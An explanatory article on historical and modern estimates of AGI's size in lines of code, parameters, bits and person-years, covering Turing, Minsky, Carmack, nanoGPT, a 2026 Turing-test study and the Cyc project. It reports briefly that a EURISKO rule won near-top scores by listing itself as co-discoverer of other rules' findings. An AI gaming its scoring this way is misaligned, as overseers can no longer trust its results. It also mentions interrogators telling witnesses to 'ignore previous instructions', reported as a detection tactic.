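# How large a project is a general AI system? Estimates of its complexity and what later systems showed

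## What is counted when the size of a general AI system is estimated?

A general AI system, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, including tasks it has not met before. Some definitions are much more demanding than others. Since 1950, researchers and programmers have tried to estimate how large a project building one would be. Some counted the parts of the machine or the facts it would have to know, while others counted lines of code, years of work, or the discoveries still missing.

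The size of an AGI affects who could build it and how it would arrive. If an AGI needs only five hundred lines of code, one person with one good idea could write it, and it might come with little warning. If it needs gigabytes of hand-written code, progress will more likely come in small steps, from many organisations that share or trade their work.

Published estimates of the size of a general AI system look hard to reconcile. A commenter on the Less Wrong forum post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) described building AGI as assembling "thousands-to-millions" of narrow AI components, each good at one job such as playing chess or making airline reservations. John Carmack, the programmer known for the video games Doom and Quake, was about to start working on AGI full time when he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *John Carmack* (2022) that the code would likely be tens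 of thousands of lines, not millions, and that one person could conceivably write it.

Carmack and the commenter could both be right, because Carmack counted the code that people write and the commenter counted the parts of the finished machine. If people had to write each of a million components, at only ten lines apiece, the program would have ten million lines and Carmack would be wrong by a factor of several hundred. But he had in mind a program that learns, and he left the learning out of his count. He said that anyone who stole the code would still have to build the right data centre and provide a "life experience curriculum". A short program of this kind could form thousands of specialised parts during training. The commenter allowed that trial and error might do much of the assembling.

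### The units

A **component** is a part of a system with its own job, whether people designed it or training produced it. Counting components shows roughly how many different things a system has to do, but not how big or difficult each one is. The number also depends on where the person counting draws the boundaries. For example, someone listing a machine's abilities might count a chess program as one component, while the people who maintain it might count a dozen.

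An **assertion** is one fact or rule entered in a knowledge base in a formal language, for instance that every dog is an animal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought in 1968 that a machine would need about a hundred thousand such elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. A count of assertions does not include the software that draws conclusions from them, or the things people know how to do but cannot put into sentences, such as recognising a face.

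**Lines of code** measure what programmers write. They are easy to count, but the total depends on the programming language and on how much of other people's software the programmers can use. It also leaves out the data and the computers.

**Bits** measure the information in code, trained networks and DNA. The human genome holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes at eight bits to the byte, and several writers have treated that as an upper limit on the size of the brain's inherited design. A raw count of bits can mislead because it counts padding and repetition the same as everything else in the file.

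A **parameter** is a number in a neural network that training adjusts. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated very roughly that a model with 10 to 100 trillion parameters might do the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He got this figure largely by extrapolating from the scores of existing models on a large collection of tests, where the best model had about half a trillion parameters. The number of parameters does not show how much text or money went into training. Barak estimated that a model a hundred times as large costs ten thousand times as much to train, because it also needs a hundred times as much text.

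A **person-year** is the work one person does in a year. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that sixty programmers working for fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, might write a program able to pass for a person in written conversation. A government or company has to pay for this work, but better tools reduce the amount needed, so a figure from 1950 does not directly apply to programmers with modern software.

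The last unit is the **new idea**. Carmack bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. This estimate counts ideas that nobody knows yet. Ideas also have no standard size, so two people who agree on the whole history of a field can still disagree widely on how many ideas it took.

| Unit | Estimate | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Thousands to millions | Less Wrong commenter, 2010 |
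| Assertions | About 100,000 elements of knowledge, for sensible everyday behaviour | Minsky, 1968 |
| Lines of code | Tens of thousands | Carmack, 2022 |
| Bits | At most about 6 billion, for the inherited design of the brain | Several writers, from the size of the genome |
| Parameters | 10 to 100 trillion | Boaz Barak, 2022 |
| Person-years | 3,000 | Turing, 1950 |
| New ideas | Fewer than six still missing | Carmack, 2022 |

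### Designed and learned complexity

Much of the apparent conflict between estimates disappears when we separate designed complexity from learned complexity. A system's designed complexity is the material people must specify themselves (code, rules and settings). Its learned complexity is the material it acquires from data and stores mainly in its parameters. The way people build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, illustrates the difference.

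Programmers first write an architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how each layer combines the numbers it receives from the layer before. The parameters start out random, so the network produces gibberish. The training program then cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds passages to the network. At each position, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The program checks how much probability the network gave the actual next token and works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have improved the prediction. It adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that helps, then moves on to more text. The network acquires whatever grammar and facts it does because they help predict the next token, not because programmers supply them.

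A network trained in this way continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on dialogues and tasks. The programmer Simon Willison has listed the training data for nanochat, a small chat model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training starts with about 24 gigabytes of web text, followed by 568,000 examples (460,000 conversations, 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 8,000 school mathematics problems) and a final set of 21,400 similar examples. According to Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), full-size models follow the same plan with trillions of tokens and hundreds of billions of parameters. Their developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

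Karpathy's earlier and simpler program *nanoGPT* (2023) shows how much the two kinds of complexity can differ. It has two main files of about 300 lines each, one that defines the network and one that trains it. In about four days on a machine with eight graphics processors, the program reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That version has 124 million learned parameters, or about 200,000 for every line of code. A programmer who wants a much bigger network can change the number of layers from 10 to 100 by typing one more zero. This adds many parameters and raises the electricity bill considerably, but it adds almost nothing to the designed complexity.

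Even this small network has no single correct line count. *nanoGPT* is short partly because it uses PyTorch, a large library of ready-made routines for neural networks. Karpathy also wrote a version of about 4,000 lines in C and CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's graphics processors. This version can train the same 124-million-parameter network on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes, according to Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, wrote a complete training program in 200 lines of plain Python with no library. He describes those lines as the "full algorithmic content" and everything beyond them as efficiency. But the program learns from a list of 32,000 names, and nobody would try to train a useful model with it. The count for essentially one method therefore runs from 200 lines to 4,000, depending on how fast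 the program has to be and how much of the code a library supplies.

Telmo Menezes raised the point about libraries in a reply to Clark's *The code for AGI will be simple* (2022), a mailing-list post that quoted Carmack's claim. Menezes partly agreed with Carmack, but noted that a few lines of modern Python rely on decades of earlier programmers' work, and asked how many lines there are in the Linux kernel. Whether to include that work depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone starting a company today can ignore the libraries because they are free, but an estimate of how much human design a language model depends on has to include them, and will then be far above 600 lines.

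Training data is harder to classify as designed or learned. Nobody wrote the text on the web in order to build an AI, so it seems fair to treat what a network takes from it as learned. But people chose and filtered that text, and they selected the 568,000 examples of conversation and problem-solving for a purpose, so a strict count would treat part of that work as design. Human abilities are just as hard to classify, since adults owe something to inheritance and a great deal to the culture that educated them. The distinction is still useful because systems like *nanoGPT* differ so much in their amounts of designed and learned complexity that the doubtful cases hardly affect the comparison.

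### The shortest program

Padding can inflate counts of both code and bits, because a careless programmer needs more lines than a careful one. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, avoids this problem. It is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because one short line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain the whole record. Changing the language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount is negligible for large objects but may matter for a 200-line program.

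No general method finds the shortest program for a given object, so any known program that produces the object gives only an upper limit on the shortest length. The definition also ignores running time, even though a short program can take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

Producing the 124-million-parameter network takes 600 lines of code and 10 billion tokens of training text. At two bytes per token, the text fills 20 gigabytes, while the finished parameters, at four bytes each, fill about half a gigabyte. The code and text combined are therefore some forty times as long as the network they produce, and the size of the network's own file is the better upper limit on its complexity. This limit is loose, because engineers can often shrink such a file tenfold if they accept a slightly different network that performs almost as well. Since the code produces nothing of interest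 without the text, its shortness is no evidence that the trained network is simple.

The idea also applies to the two estimates at the start. The same Less Wrong commenter suspected that the Kolmogorov complexity of any AGI is so high that a few human brains could not hold its source code. If the commenter meant the system after it has learned, Carmack could agree, since nobody could memorise even 124 million numbers. If they meant the program that people write, which is how most readers would understand "source code", then the two disagree, and their estimates use the same unit.

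### What a test can show

Nobody knows how to convert between most of these units. When Boaz Barak compared models with the brain, he cited an estimate that puts the brain at 100 trillion parameters but called it hand-wavy, since nobody knows how many parameters correspond to a neuron or a synapse, and there is no reason to expect a network and a brain to get the same ability out of each one. Carmack, looking at similar figures, guessed that an AGI would need far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Lines of code can't be readily converted into components either. An undisputed AGI with 20,000 lines of code would confirm Carmack's estimate but leave open the claim about thousands of components. Settling that claim would require examining the trained network and finding a defensible way to count its components. A fair test therefore compares an estimate with later systems in the unit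 the estimator chose.

Estimates also differ in whether they claim that a certain amount is necessary or that it is enough. One small system that works refutes a claim that AGI must be large. To refute a claim that a hundred thousand facts would be enough, somebody has to enter the facts and find that the machine still does not behave sensibly.

Even in the right unit, the test is still only partial, because people disagree on whether present systems are general. Boaz Barak found that people meant four different things by AGI: a system that does well on benchmarks such as IQ tests and the Turing test; one that can replace an above-average worker in many industries; AI that has actually changed or replaced a large share of jobs; and something conscious or superintelligent. The definition at the head of this section is closest to the system that can replace a worker. Barak dismissed the benchmark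 version as more of a "parlor trick", and the history of computer chess supports him, since early researchers wrongly assumed that a program able to win the world championship would have to be generally intelligent.

If test scores are enough to establish that a system is an AGI, existing language models already qualify, and their code and parameters show how large an AGI is. If an AGI must also work as a colleague who remembers what it did last year, those figures may describe a different kind of machine. The code of today's models is then at best a lower limit, and only if the missing abilities turn out to be additions to the present design, since an entirely different design could be shorter. Boaz Barak expected something like the first case, with a large model at the core of the system and other components around it that would need new ideas.

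## How large did Turing and Minsky expect a thinking program to be?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing gave two figures for the size of a thinking program, one in bits and the other in years of work. Both depend on the test he proposed in the same paper, the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is the person. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 (a billion) bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

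### A billion bits and sixty programmers

A billion (10^9) binary digits, or bits, fill 125 megabytes. That was about six thousand times the storage of the Manchester computer Turing was using, which held about 165,000 bits. He based the figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he inclined to the lower values. He also believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of this capacity, and that most of it probably holds visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9 bits, at least when the machine's human rival was blind. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10^9 bits.

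Little of this rested on measurement. Turing knew the capacity of the Manchester computer, and the letters in an encyclopaedia can be counted. But estimates of the brain's capacity differed by a factor of 100,000, and he gave no evidence for preferring the low end or for the fraction he assumed thinking uses. His 10^9 is a tenth of the lowest estimate, and the same fraction of the highest would have been 10^14.

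Turing estimated the labour from his own output alone, which was about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, one person would need a million days to write a billion digits. He therefore wrote that sixty workers, "working steadily through the fifty years", might do the job. That is 3,000 person-years, with each person working about 333 days a year. At a more usual 250 days a year, it would take 4,000 person-years.

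Turing assumed that nothing went into the wastepaper basket. Programmers discard and correct much of what they write, so this assumption makes his total too low. He also assumed that people would fill the entire store by hand, which may make the total too high, because a running program needs some of the store for its working data.

Turing's figures can also be roughly converted into lines of code. The sample instruction in his paper has ten decimal digits, or about 33 bits, so a thousand bits a day is about thirty instructions, and the whole program has about thirty million. That is around a thousand times Carmack's estimate of tens of thousands of lines. Part of the difference is that one line of Python does the work of many machine instructions. The rest comes from Turing's assumption, up to this point in his argument, that people would write everything the machine knows.

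### The child machine

Turing thought 3,000 person-years was too long and wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He reasoned that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggested that people could write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's.

Turing hoped that the child program would be small. He presumed that a child's brain is something like a notebook fresh from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". His paper doesn't estimate how much code the child program would need. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. If adults spend, say, fifty person-years bringing up and schooling one child, the teaching would take a sixtieth of the labour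 of writing the adult program by hand.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this process with evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. The labour saved therefore depends on the number of attempts, and after sixty failures at fifty person-years each, the method would have taken as much work as the one it replaced.

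Turing also saw that the teaching method limits how fast a machine can learn. A teacher who can only reward or punish conveys at most one bit of information with each reward or punishment. At one a second, day and night, conveying a billion bits would take almost 32 years. He therefore wanted another channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give the machine orders.

Turing left open how much to build into the child machine at the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would take up most of its memory. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He hoped the child program would be small, but in 1950 he had almost no evidence for this.

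In this proposal, the child program is the designed complexity and what education adds is the learned complexity. The 10^9 bits include both, so the fair comparison is with a whole trained network.

### Testing the storage figure

The smallest version of GPT-2, which *nanoGPT* reproduces, has 124 million parameters. At eight bits each, they take up 992 million bits, almost exactly the size Turing had in mind. The model can write grammatical English but soon goes off topic. The models that have done well in controlled versions of the imitation game are much larger.

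In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game in Turing's form, with one interrogator, one human witness and one machine. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes before choosing which witness was human. The machines were the language models GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

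Every language model received a prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
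|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at 50 per cent, where interrogators do no better than guessing. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached it only with the persona. Turing's forecast required only 30 per cent. Both models reached that mark even without the persona when the two groups were combined, though not among the undergraduates alone.

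LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. At eight bits each, they hold 3.2 trillion bits, over three thousand times Turing's figure. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5. LLaMa's result puts only an upper limit on the storage that this version of the game requires, so it does not show that Turing was wrong to claim a billion bits would be enough.

The transcripts suggest that the requirement is well below that limit. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Those who judged a witness to be human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were right more often than most. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing what they knew. Much of what LLaMa stores, such as programming and foreign languages,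 is of no use to a witness posing as a slangy nineteen-year-old.

The persona results also show that success depended on more than storage. GPT-4.5 has the same parameters with and without the persona, yet it won 73 per cent of games with it and 36 per cent without. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a similar result from an earlier, two-player version of the game. People took GPT-3.5 for a human in 20 per cent of games and ELIZA in 22 per cent, although GPT-3.5 is a vastly larger program. GPT-4 reached 49.7 per cent with its best prompt, compared with 66 per cent for real people.

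One objection to the 2026 result is that the people who wrote the persona deserve part of the credit. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, removing the need for the prompt. They concede that the models were poor at working out on their own what would make them seem human. The objection matters little for an estimate of size, since a written prompt is tiny compared with trillions of bits.

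A more damaging objection is that Turing's mark is a poor measure of how much storage intelligence needs. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot far smaller than a billion bits, came within three percentage points of it among the online workers. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine, and the interrogators usually could. But some chose it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they did not expect that of an AI.

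Five minutes is also short, and the median conversation had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a further 396 games of fifteen minutes, with a median of 22 messages. GPT-5, used because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games with the persona and LLaMa won 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. The extra time helped interrogators identify ELIZA but not the language models. However, Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts, pay interrogators for correct answers or let them practise with feedback. The most accurate interrogators in the five-minute games typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, which suggests that some training would make the game harder for the machine.

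Critics may also say that the persona wins by tricks of style. Jones and Bergen reply that a bad style can make a machine lose, but tricks alone cannot make it win, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This reply is less convincing for short conversations about someone's day, because an interrogator who finds nothing robotic in either witness has to guess, and guessing gives the machine 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 did considerably better than that, but it was given a persona and the human witnesses were not. Jones and Bergen recognise that a persona fitting people's idea of a casual young person could account for some of the difference.

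Turing imagined a stricter test. In his examples the interrogator asks for a sonnet, an addition and a chess move, and he wanted the game to cover almost any field of human endeavour. Five minutes of such questions would draw on much more of the machine's store, so a network that could barely manage small talk might fail. The 10^9 figure has not been tested this way. To confirm it, a network of about GPT-2's size, or another program that small, would have to pass such an interrogation.

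Turing was right that storage would not be the main difficulty, but wrong about the date. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had far more than 125 megabytes of disk space, but no program could pass his test. He also thought computers probably didn't need to be any faster, since parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Training has turned out to need far more speed. *nanoGPT* takes days to produce a network of the size Turing estimated, on processors that can each do trillions of operations a second.

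### Minsky's count of common sense

Turing's estimate of a billion bits covers everything in the machine, whereas Marvin Minsky counted separate pieces of knowledge. His figure of a hundred thousand elements for sensible everyday behaviour comes from the introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a collection of early AI research that he edited. In *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) asks how much a typical person knows. He says in a note to the chapter's last section, *Knowledge needs Multiple Representations*, that he adapted the passage from the 1968 introduction.

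Minsky started with language: everyone knows thousands of words, and each may be linked to as many as a thousand other items. People also know hundreds of uses and properties of thousands of common objects. A person may know thousands of things about tens of other people, hundreds of things about hundreds of people, and tens of things about as many as a thousand. Minsky concluded that a person knows perhaps a million things in each important realm. He wrote that it is easy to think of a dozen such realms but hard to think of a hundred. A machine that reasons as people do might therefore need only "a few dozen millions of items of knowledge".

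The argument relies on rough rounding. If "thousands" means three thousand, "hundreds" three hundred and "tens" thirty, words give three million links, objects give 900,000 facts and acquaintances about 200,000. A million is a reasonable middle value, but nobody had counted one person's links for even a single word, and the number of realms depends on how finely one divides the world. The total is also several hundred times the 1968 figure. Part of the increase may reflect a higher standard, since humanlike reasoning requires more than sensible behaviour in ordinary situations. Even so, the same author used a similar method both times and got very different totals, so the method does not constrain the answer much.

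Minsky's one piece of experimental evidence came from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who concluded in 1986 that over any extended period none of his subjects learned faster than about two bits a second, whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. Minsky calculated that a lifetime of learning at this rate would produce no more than four billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Four billion bits spread over thirty million items is about 130 bits per item, enough for a short phrase, so the two estimates are at least compatible.

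Four billion bits is also only four times Turing's figure, although Turing started from the size of the brain and Landauer from experiments on learning. LLaMa's parameters take up 800 times as much space. Either the model holds far more knowledge than any one person or it stores that knowledge less compactly, and probably both are true. Minsky admitted, however, that sensory and motor skills might involve much larger amounts of information, and that there was no good way to measure them.

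Most of the knowledge Minsky counted was common sense, because expert knowledge had turned out to be surprisingly small. He observed in *Uncommon Sense*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), that early programs for logic and calculus had solved college-level problems with no more than a hundred or so facts each. A child who builds a house of blocks has to know about shapes, colours, space, time, support and balance. Understanding everyday sentences also takes common sense. The 2005 chapter uses an example from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat: "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips." To understand it, a reader has to know, among other things, that Fred is a customer in a restaurant, that he is hungry, that he means potato chips, not wood chips, and that he expects a portion within minutes.

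Minsky thought a machine would need more than a list of such facts to think. He wrote that knowledge is useless without effective ways of applying it to problems, and that applying it also takes large bodies of skill. *The Society of Mind* describes how a mind might organize these skills. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, the theory grew out of discussions between Minsky and Seymour Papert in the early 1970s at MIT, in a laboratory that worked on vision, language, learning and robot hands. In the book, a mind consists of many small processes called agents, which are not intelligent alone but produce intelligence by working together. When a child builds a tower, one agent finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place. The 1968 figure counts facts and leaves out agents, so it covers only part of the machine Minsky had in mind by 1986.

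Minsky was also sceptical of Turing's short cut of building a child machine and teaching it. He wrote in 2005 that several projects had tried to build a "baby-machine", and that each had made progress at first and then stopped extending itself, probably because it failed to develop good new ways of representing knowledge. He ruled out only child machines that start from scratch, since he thought human babies are born with intricate ways of learning. He thought very large neural networks could learn useful things, but he expected them never to "develop much cleverness", because they represent everything they know as numbers. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa are neural networks of this kind, and they can hold a conversation well enough for strangers to take them for people. However well the imitation game measures intelligence, these systems are hard to reconcile with his forecast.

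Language models leave Minsky's own estimate untested because they do not store knowledge as separate items that are easy to count. The direct test is to enter the facts by hand, which Lenat set out to do in 1984 with Cyc. Minsky called it the first large-scale attempt to catalogue commonsense knowledge.

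## How did the estimates for the Cyc project compare with forty years of work?

Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", is a very large collection of facts and rules about the everyday world, with software that draws conclusions from them. Doug Lenat started it in July 1984 and worked on it until he died in 2023. He and his staff wrote the facts in a formal language that a computer could reason with. Cyc belonged to MCC, an American research consortium in Austin, Texas, until the end of 1994, when it moved to Lenat's company, Cycorp.

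Lenat planned to enter by hand only enough common sense for Cyc to start reading ordinary text and adding to its own knowledge. He compared this hand entry with priming a pump. Once Cyc had caught up with what people know, it would run experiments to find out more. His estimates were therefore claims about how much knowledge a machine needs before it can start learning by itself.

### Two programs that ran out of ideas

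Liu's 2025 history of the project, *Cyc*, traces the plan to two programs Lenat had written earlier. The first, AM (Automated Mathematician), was his 1976 doctoral project. Lenat gave it 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting mathematics. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each scored by how promising it looked. It took the highest-scoring task and applied whichever rules fitted, which produced new examples, new concepts and further tasks. One rule told it to broaden any concept that had very few examples. In this way AM reportedly arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

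After that, AM's output declined into trivial arithmetic. AM could invent concepts but not rules. Lenat reasoned that a typical discovery used about two dozen rules and a typical rule contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so a program with a few hundred rules would make a few hundred discoveries and then stop.

EURISKO, the second program, could invent rules as well. Its best-known success was winning a 1981 tournament of the game Traveller, in which players design fleets of warships on a fixed budget. Most entrants built about twenty huge ships, while EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit, because every morning he had gone through the night's results, deleted bad rules and added others. One bad rule had earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a co-discoverer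 of whatever other rules found. EURISKO also stopped making progress eventually, because it relied on rules about rules to make new ones, and those were exhausted after a dozen or so uses.

Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they know so much about many things that they can always find an analogy. A doctor who has run out of ideas can think of the disease as an enemy army and borrow from military strategy. A program would need a comparable store of knowledge to do the same.

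Lenat's two programs are weak evidence for this. He didn't publish the code for either, and in 1984 the researchers Ritchie and Hanna argued that his thesis misdescribed how AM worked, so outsiders couldn't tell which part of it produced the discoveries. Even if Lenat was right about why the programs stopped, they show only that a few hundred rules eventually stop producing discoveries, not that common sense would fix this or that people have to enter it by hand.

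Lenat had a separate argument for entering knowledge by hand, set out in the project's first published plan, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985). People learn something new by noticing what it resembles and recording the differences, so a program that knows little can learn little. The program also couldn't start from an existing encyclopedia, because the software of 1985 could extract practically nothing from raw text.

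The plan also promised to make expert systems more reliable. These programs, which companies used in the 1980s, applied a specialist's rules and broke down when a case fell outside what their builders had foreseen. Suppose a medical program has the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. A specialist who adds this rule to Cyc must also state what kind of event a doctor's question is, by pointing to the existing entry for asking. Asking is a kind of communication, and Cyc already has entries stating that communication works only if the listener understands and the speaker wants to convey the message. Asking also relies on accurate memory. By negating each of these conditions, the program finds six exceptions that the specialist never mentioned, such as that the patient misunderstood the question, lied or remembered wrongly.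 The same few general facts would improve every rule about interviews.

### What one short article required

Lenat and colleagues demonstrated their method on the first article they tried, a three-sentence entry on coke in a one-volume encyclopedia. According to the entry, coke is a hard, grey, porous fuel with a high carbon content. It is left after bituminous coal is heated for a while without air. Blast furnaces use it to extract metals from ores.

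The team first wrote down what the article states. Cyc at that time stored knowledge in frames. A frame is a form about one thing, with named blanks called slots. The frame for coke had slots for its kind (solid fuel), colour, ingredients, hardness and porosity, and for the processes that consume and produce it. Those two processes, smelting and coking, needed frames of their own. So did each kind of slot and each value in a slot, because the program could not interpret "hardness", "heating" or "bituminous coal" without them. Encoding three sentences therefore took dozens of frames. The team also had to replace the hardness slot with one that compares a thing with others of its kind, because coke is hard for a fuel but not compared with steel.

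In the second step, they moved each fact to the most general frame for which it holds. For example, nearly everything they had written about irrigation turned out to be true of transport in general. Once they had moved those facts to a frame for transport, they could quickly add evaporation, cloud formation and rain as three more ways of transporting water.

The third step was to add what the writer of the article had assumed every reader knew. For example, if you split a piece of coke, each half is a piece of coke. Fuels are grouped by what they do and can look quite different. A process may leave a residue where it ran. People run an industrial process because they value the results more than the materials. Lenat and colleagues were surprised by how much of this unstated knowledge concerned economics and human motives, even in an article about coke. Ten years later, Lenat (1995) was still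 using similar examples, writing that if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

In the fourth step, the team looked for facts that connect one sentence with the next. The coke article needed none because its sentences could stand in any order, but stories need many. "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" makes sense only to someone who assumes that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. To explain why he would have heard it, they added that people report the deaths of the famous, then that people are curious and like to seem important, and finally a tree of human goals.

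The last step was to collect questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer. Whenever Cyc got one wrong, the team added the missing fact or method of reasoning.

Each hidden fact may rest on other hidden facts, so the third step could go on for ever. Lenat and colleagues recognised this but reported that in practice the chain soon ended in basic facts about physics, economics and motivation. The project's total cost depended on whether this remained true.

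### How they arrived at 150 person-years

Lenat and colleagues judged that encyclopedia articles fall into about 400 types. Two articles are of the same type if someone can produce one by copying the other and editing the details. The articles on lions and tigers are of the same type, but those on cheese and cheese-making are not. The researchers would encode one article of each type, about a thousand paragraphs in all. Then, from 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would add the remaining 99 per cent by copying and editing. To enter Britannia metal, for instance, they would copy the frame for pewter and change whatever differs between the two alloys.

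A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, a rate the team called conservative, the work would take 30,000 person-days. The team put this at about 150 person-years, or five years for thirty people, which implies 200 working days a year.

The paragraph count may be too low. The 400 chosen articles averaged two and a half paragraphs, and if all 30,000 were that long, the work would take 375 person-years. Choosing a bigger encyclopedia would have raised the estimate far more. By the team's comparison, the Encyclopaedia Britannica has nine times as many articles, each about five times as long. At the same rate, the Britannica would take 6,750 person-years.

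The most important assumption was that new articles would soon need little new common sense. In the autumn of 1985, an average article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles.

Their other figures show how steep this fall had to be. They expected Cyc to contain about 10,000 frames after the first 400 articles, roughly half of them common-sense concepts. That averages 12 or 13 concepts per article, so the rate would already have to drop during this phase. They also expected these 5,000 or so concepts to be half of all the common sense they would need, so the other 30,000 articles would together add only about 5,000 more. At 0.1 per article, most of those articles would add nearly 3,000, leaving a little over 2,000 for the few thousand articles in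 between. The rate would therefore have to fall below one per article almost as soon as the first 400 were finished.

If each article had continued to require two dozen new common-sense frames, the encyclopedia would have needed about 720,000 of them instead of 10,000. Cycorp later estimated that a rule takes about 80 minutes to write, test and correct. If each new frame needed only one rule, two dozen frames would add four days of work to every article, raising the total from 150 person-years to 750.

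There was some reason to expect the rate of new entries to fall. Once the frame for transport exists, it can be reused for irrigation, rain and postal deliveries, and someone who has described lions should have little to add about panthers. But the definition of a type makes the argument partly circular. An article that needs a lot of new common sense can't be produced by copying and editing an existing one, so by definition it belongs to a new type. Claiming that there are 400 types is therefore much the same as claiming that new entries will become less frequent, and in 1985 both claims rested on scores of articles the team had looked at and a much smaller number it had encoded.

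Lenat and colleagues called the 0.1 a guess and said what they would do if they were wrong. If the rate did not fall, the people entering articles would need tools to add common sense themselves, and the team might have to attach Cyc to simulations of the world to keep it from "continuing to explode in size". If the team could not encode the 400 types within a few years, they would rethink the entire project.

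### How the target moved

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules, but accounts differ on how much labour he expected this to take. Some give 350 person-years, while others give at least 1,000 and probably twice that. The project eventually took about 2,000 person-years, so the lowest figure was too low by a factor of nearly six and the highest was almost exactly right. Even if he did predict the labour correctly, he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred about what it would produce.

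Around 1990 the team switched from encoding what encyclopedias contain to encoding what they leave out, which Lenat described as going from the black ink to the white space around it. The team also replaced frames with a richer logical language, which can express statements about beliefs, possibilities and other statements, and re-entered much of what they had already encoded.

After this, Lenat and his colleagues mostly counted assertions, or sometimes concepts. One frame yields several assertions. For example, the first frame for coke had seven slots with information about coke, so it would become about seven assertions. The encyclopedia the team planned in 1985 would have had at least 40,000 frames (10,000 for the first phase and one for each later article), or about 300,000 assertions at the same rate. On this rough conversion, Cyc was several times as large as its first target by the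 early 1990s.

| Date | Entered so far | Thought necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A few articles | 30,000 articles, 150 person-years |
| 1986 | | 250,000 rules; 350 or at least 1,000 person-years |
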